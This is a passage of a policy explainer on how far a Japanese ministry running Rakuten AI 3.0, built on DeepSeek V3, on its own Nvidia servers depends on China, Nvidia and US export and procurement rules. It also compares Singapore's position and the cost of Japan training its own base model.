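Suppose a Japanese ministry uses vLLM on its own Nvidia servers to run Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten built on DeepSeek V3. The table shows what the ministry controls and what still depends on others.

| Ability | What the ministry can do | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read vLLM's code and test the weights without limit | DeepSeek has not published the training data, and Nvidia keeps its firmware closed |
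| Change | Fine-tune the model on Japanese documents and edit the open software | DeepSeek, and perhaps Beijing, decide whether a better base model appears |
| Stop | Shut down its own servers at any time | It can't stop anyone else from running the same weights |
| Replace | Load another open model on the same servers | New Nvidia servers depend on Nvidia's supply and on US export policy |
| Trace | Log every use on its own servers | It can't find out exactly what went into DeepSeek V3 |

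The ministry is well protected against a sudden cut-off. Neither a letter like the one Anthropic received in June nor a Chinese export ban would affect it, because the weights are already on its disks. But it has to trust Nvidia's August 2025 statement that its chips have no kill switch, because outsiders can't fully check this while the firmware is closed.

The ministry could even prepare for a long embargo on chips by buying spare servers. Suppose it needs 100 servers and 5% of its servers fail beyond repair each year. After five years, 77% (0.95⁵) would still work, so if it bought 130 at the start, it would have about 100 left. The spares would keep the present service going, but the ministry couldn't expand it or run much larger models.

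Singapore is in a weaker position than Japan. In November 2025 its national programme, AI Singapore, released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Alibaba's Qwen, so it also depends on China for a base model. Since November 2026, the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, but not to Japan. The rule has an exception for companies based in the United States.

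American procurement rules could also limit the use of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model built on one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The order for civilian agencies covers products developed using DeepSeek's models, so a Japanese company that sells to those agencies would probably have to leave Rakuten's model out of the products it sells them. This might be true even if the model ran in Tokyo without any connection to China.

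Japan could reduce its dependence on China by training its own base model. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, a small sum for a government, but staff, data and earlier experiments would make the total much higher. A Japanese team would also have to repeat the work every year or so to keep up, and would probably do it on American chips.
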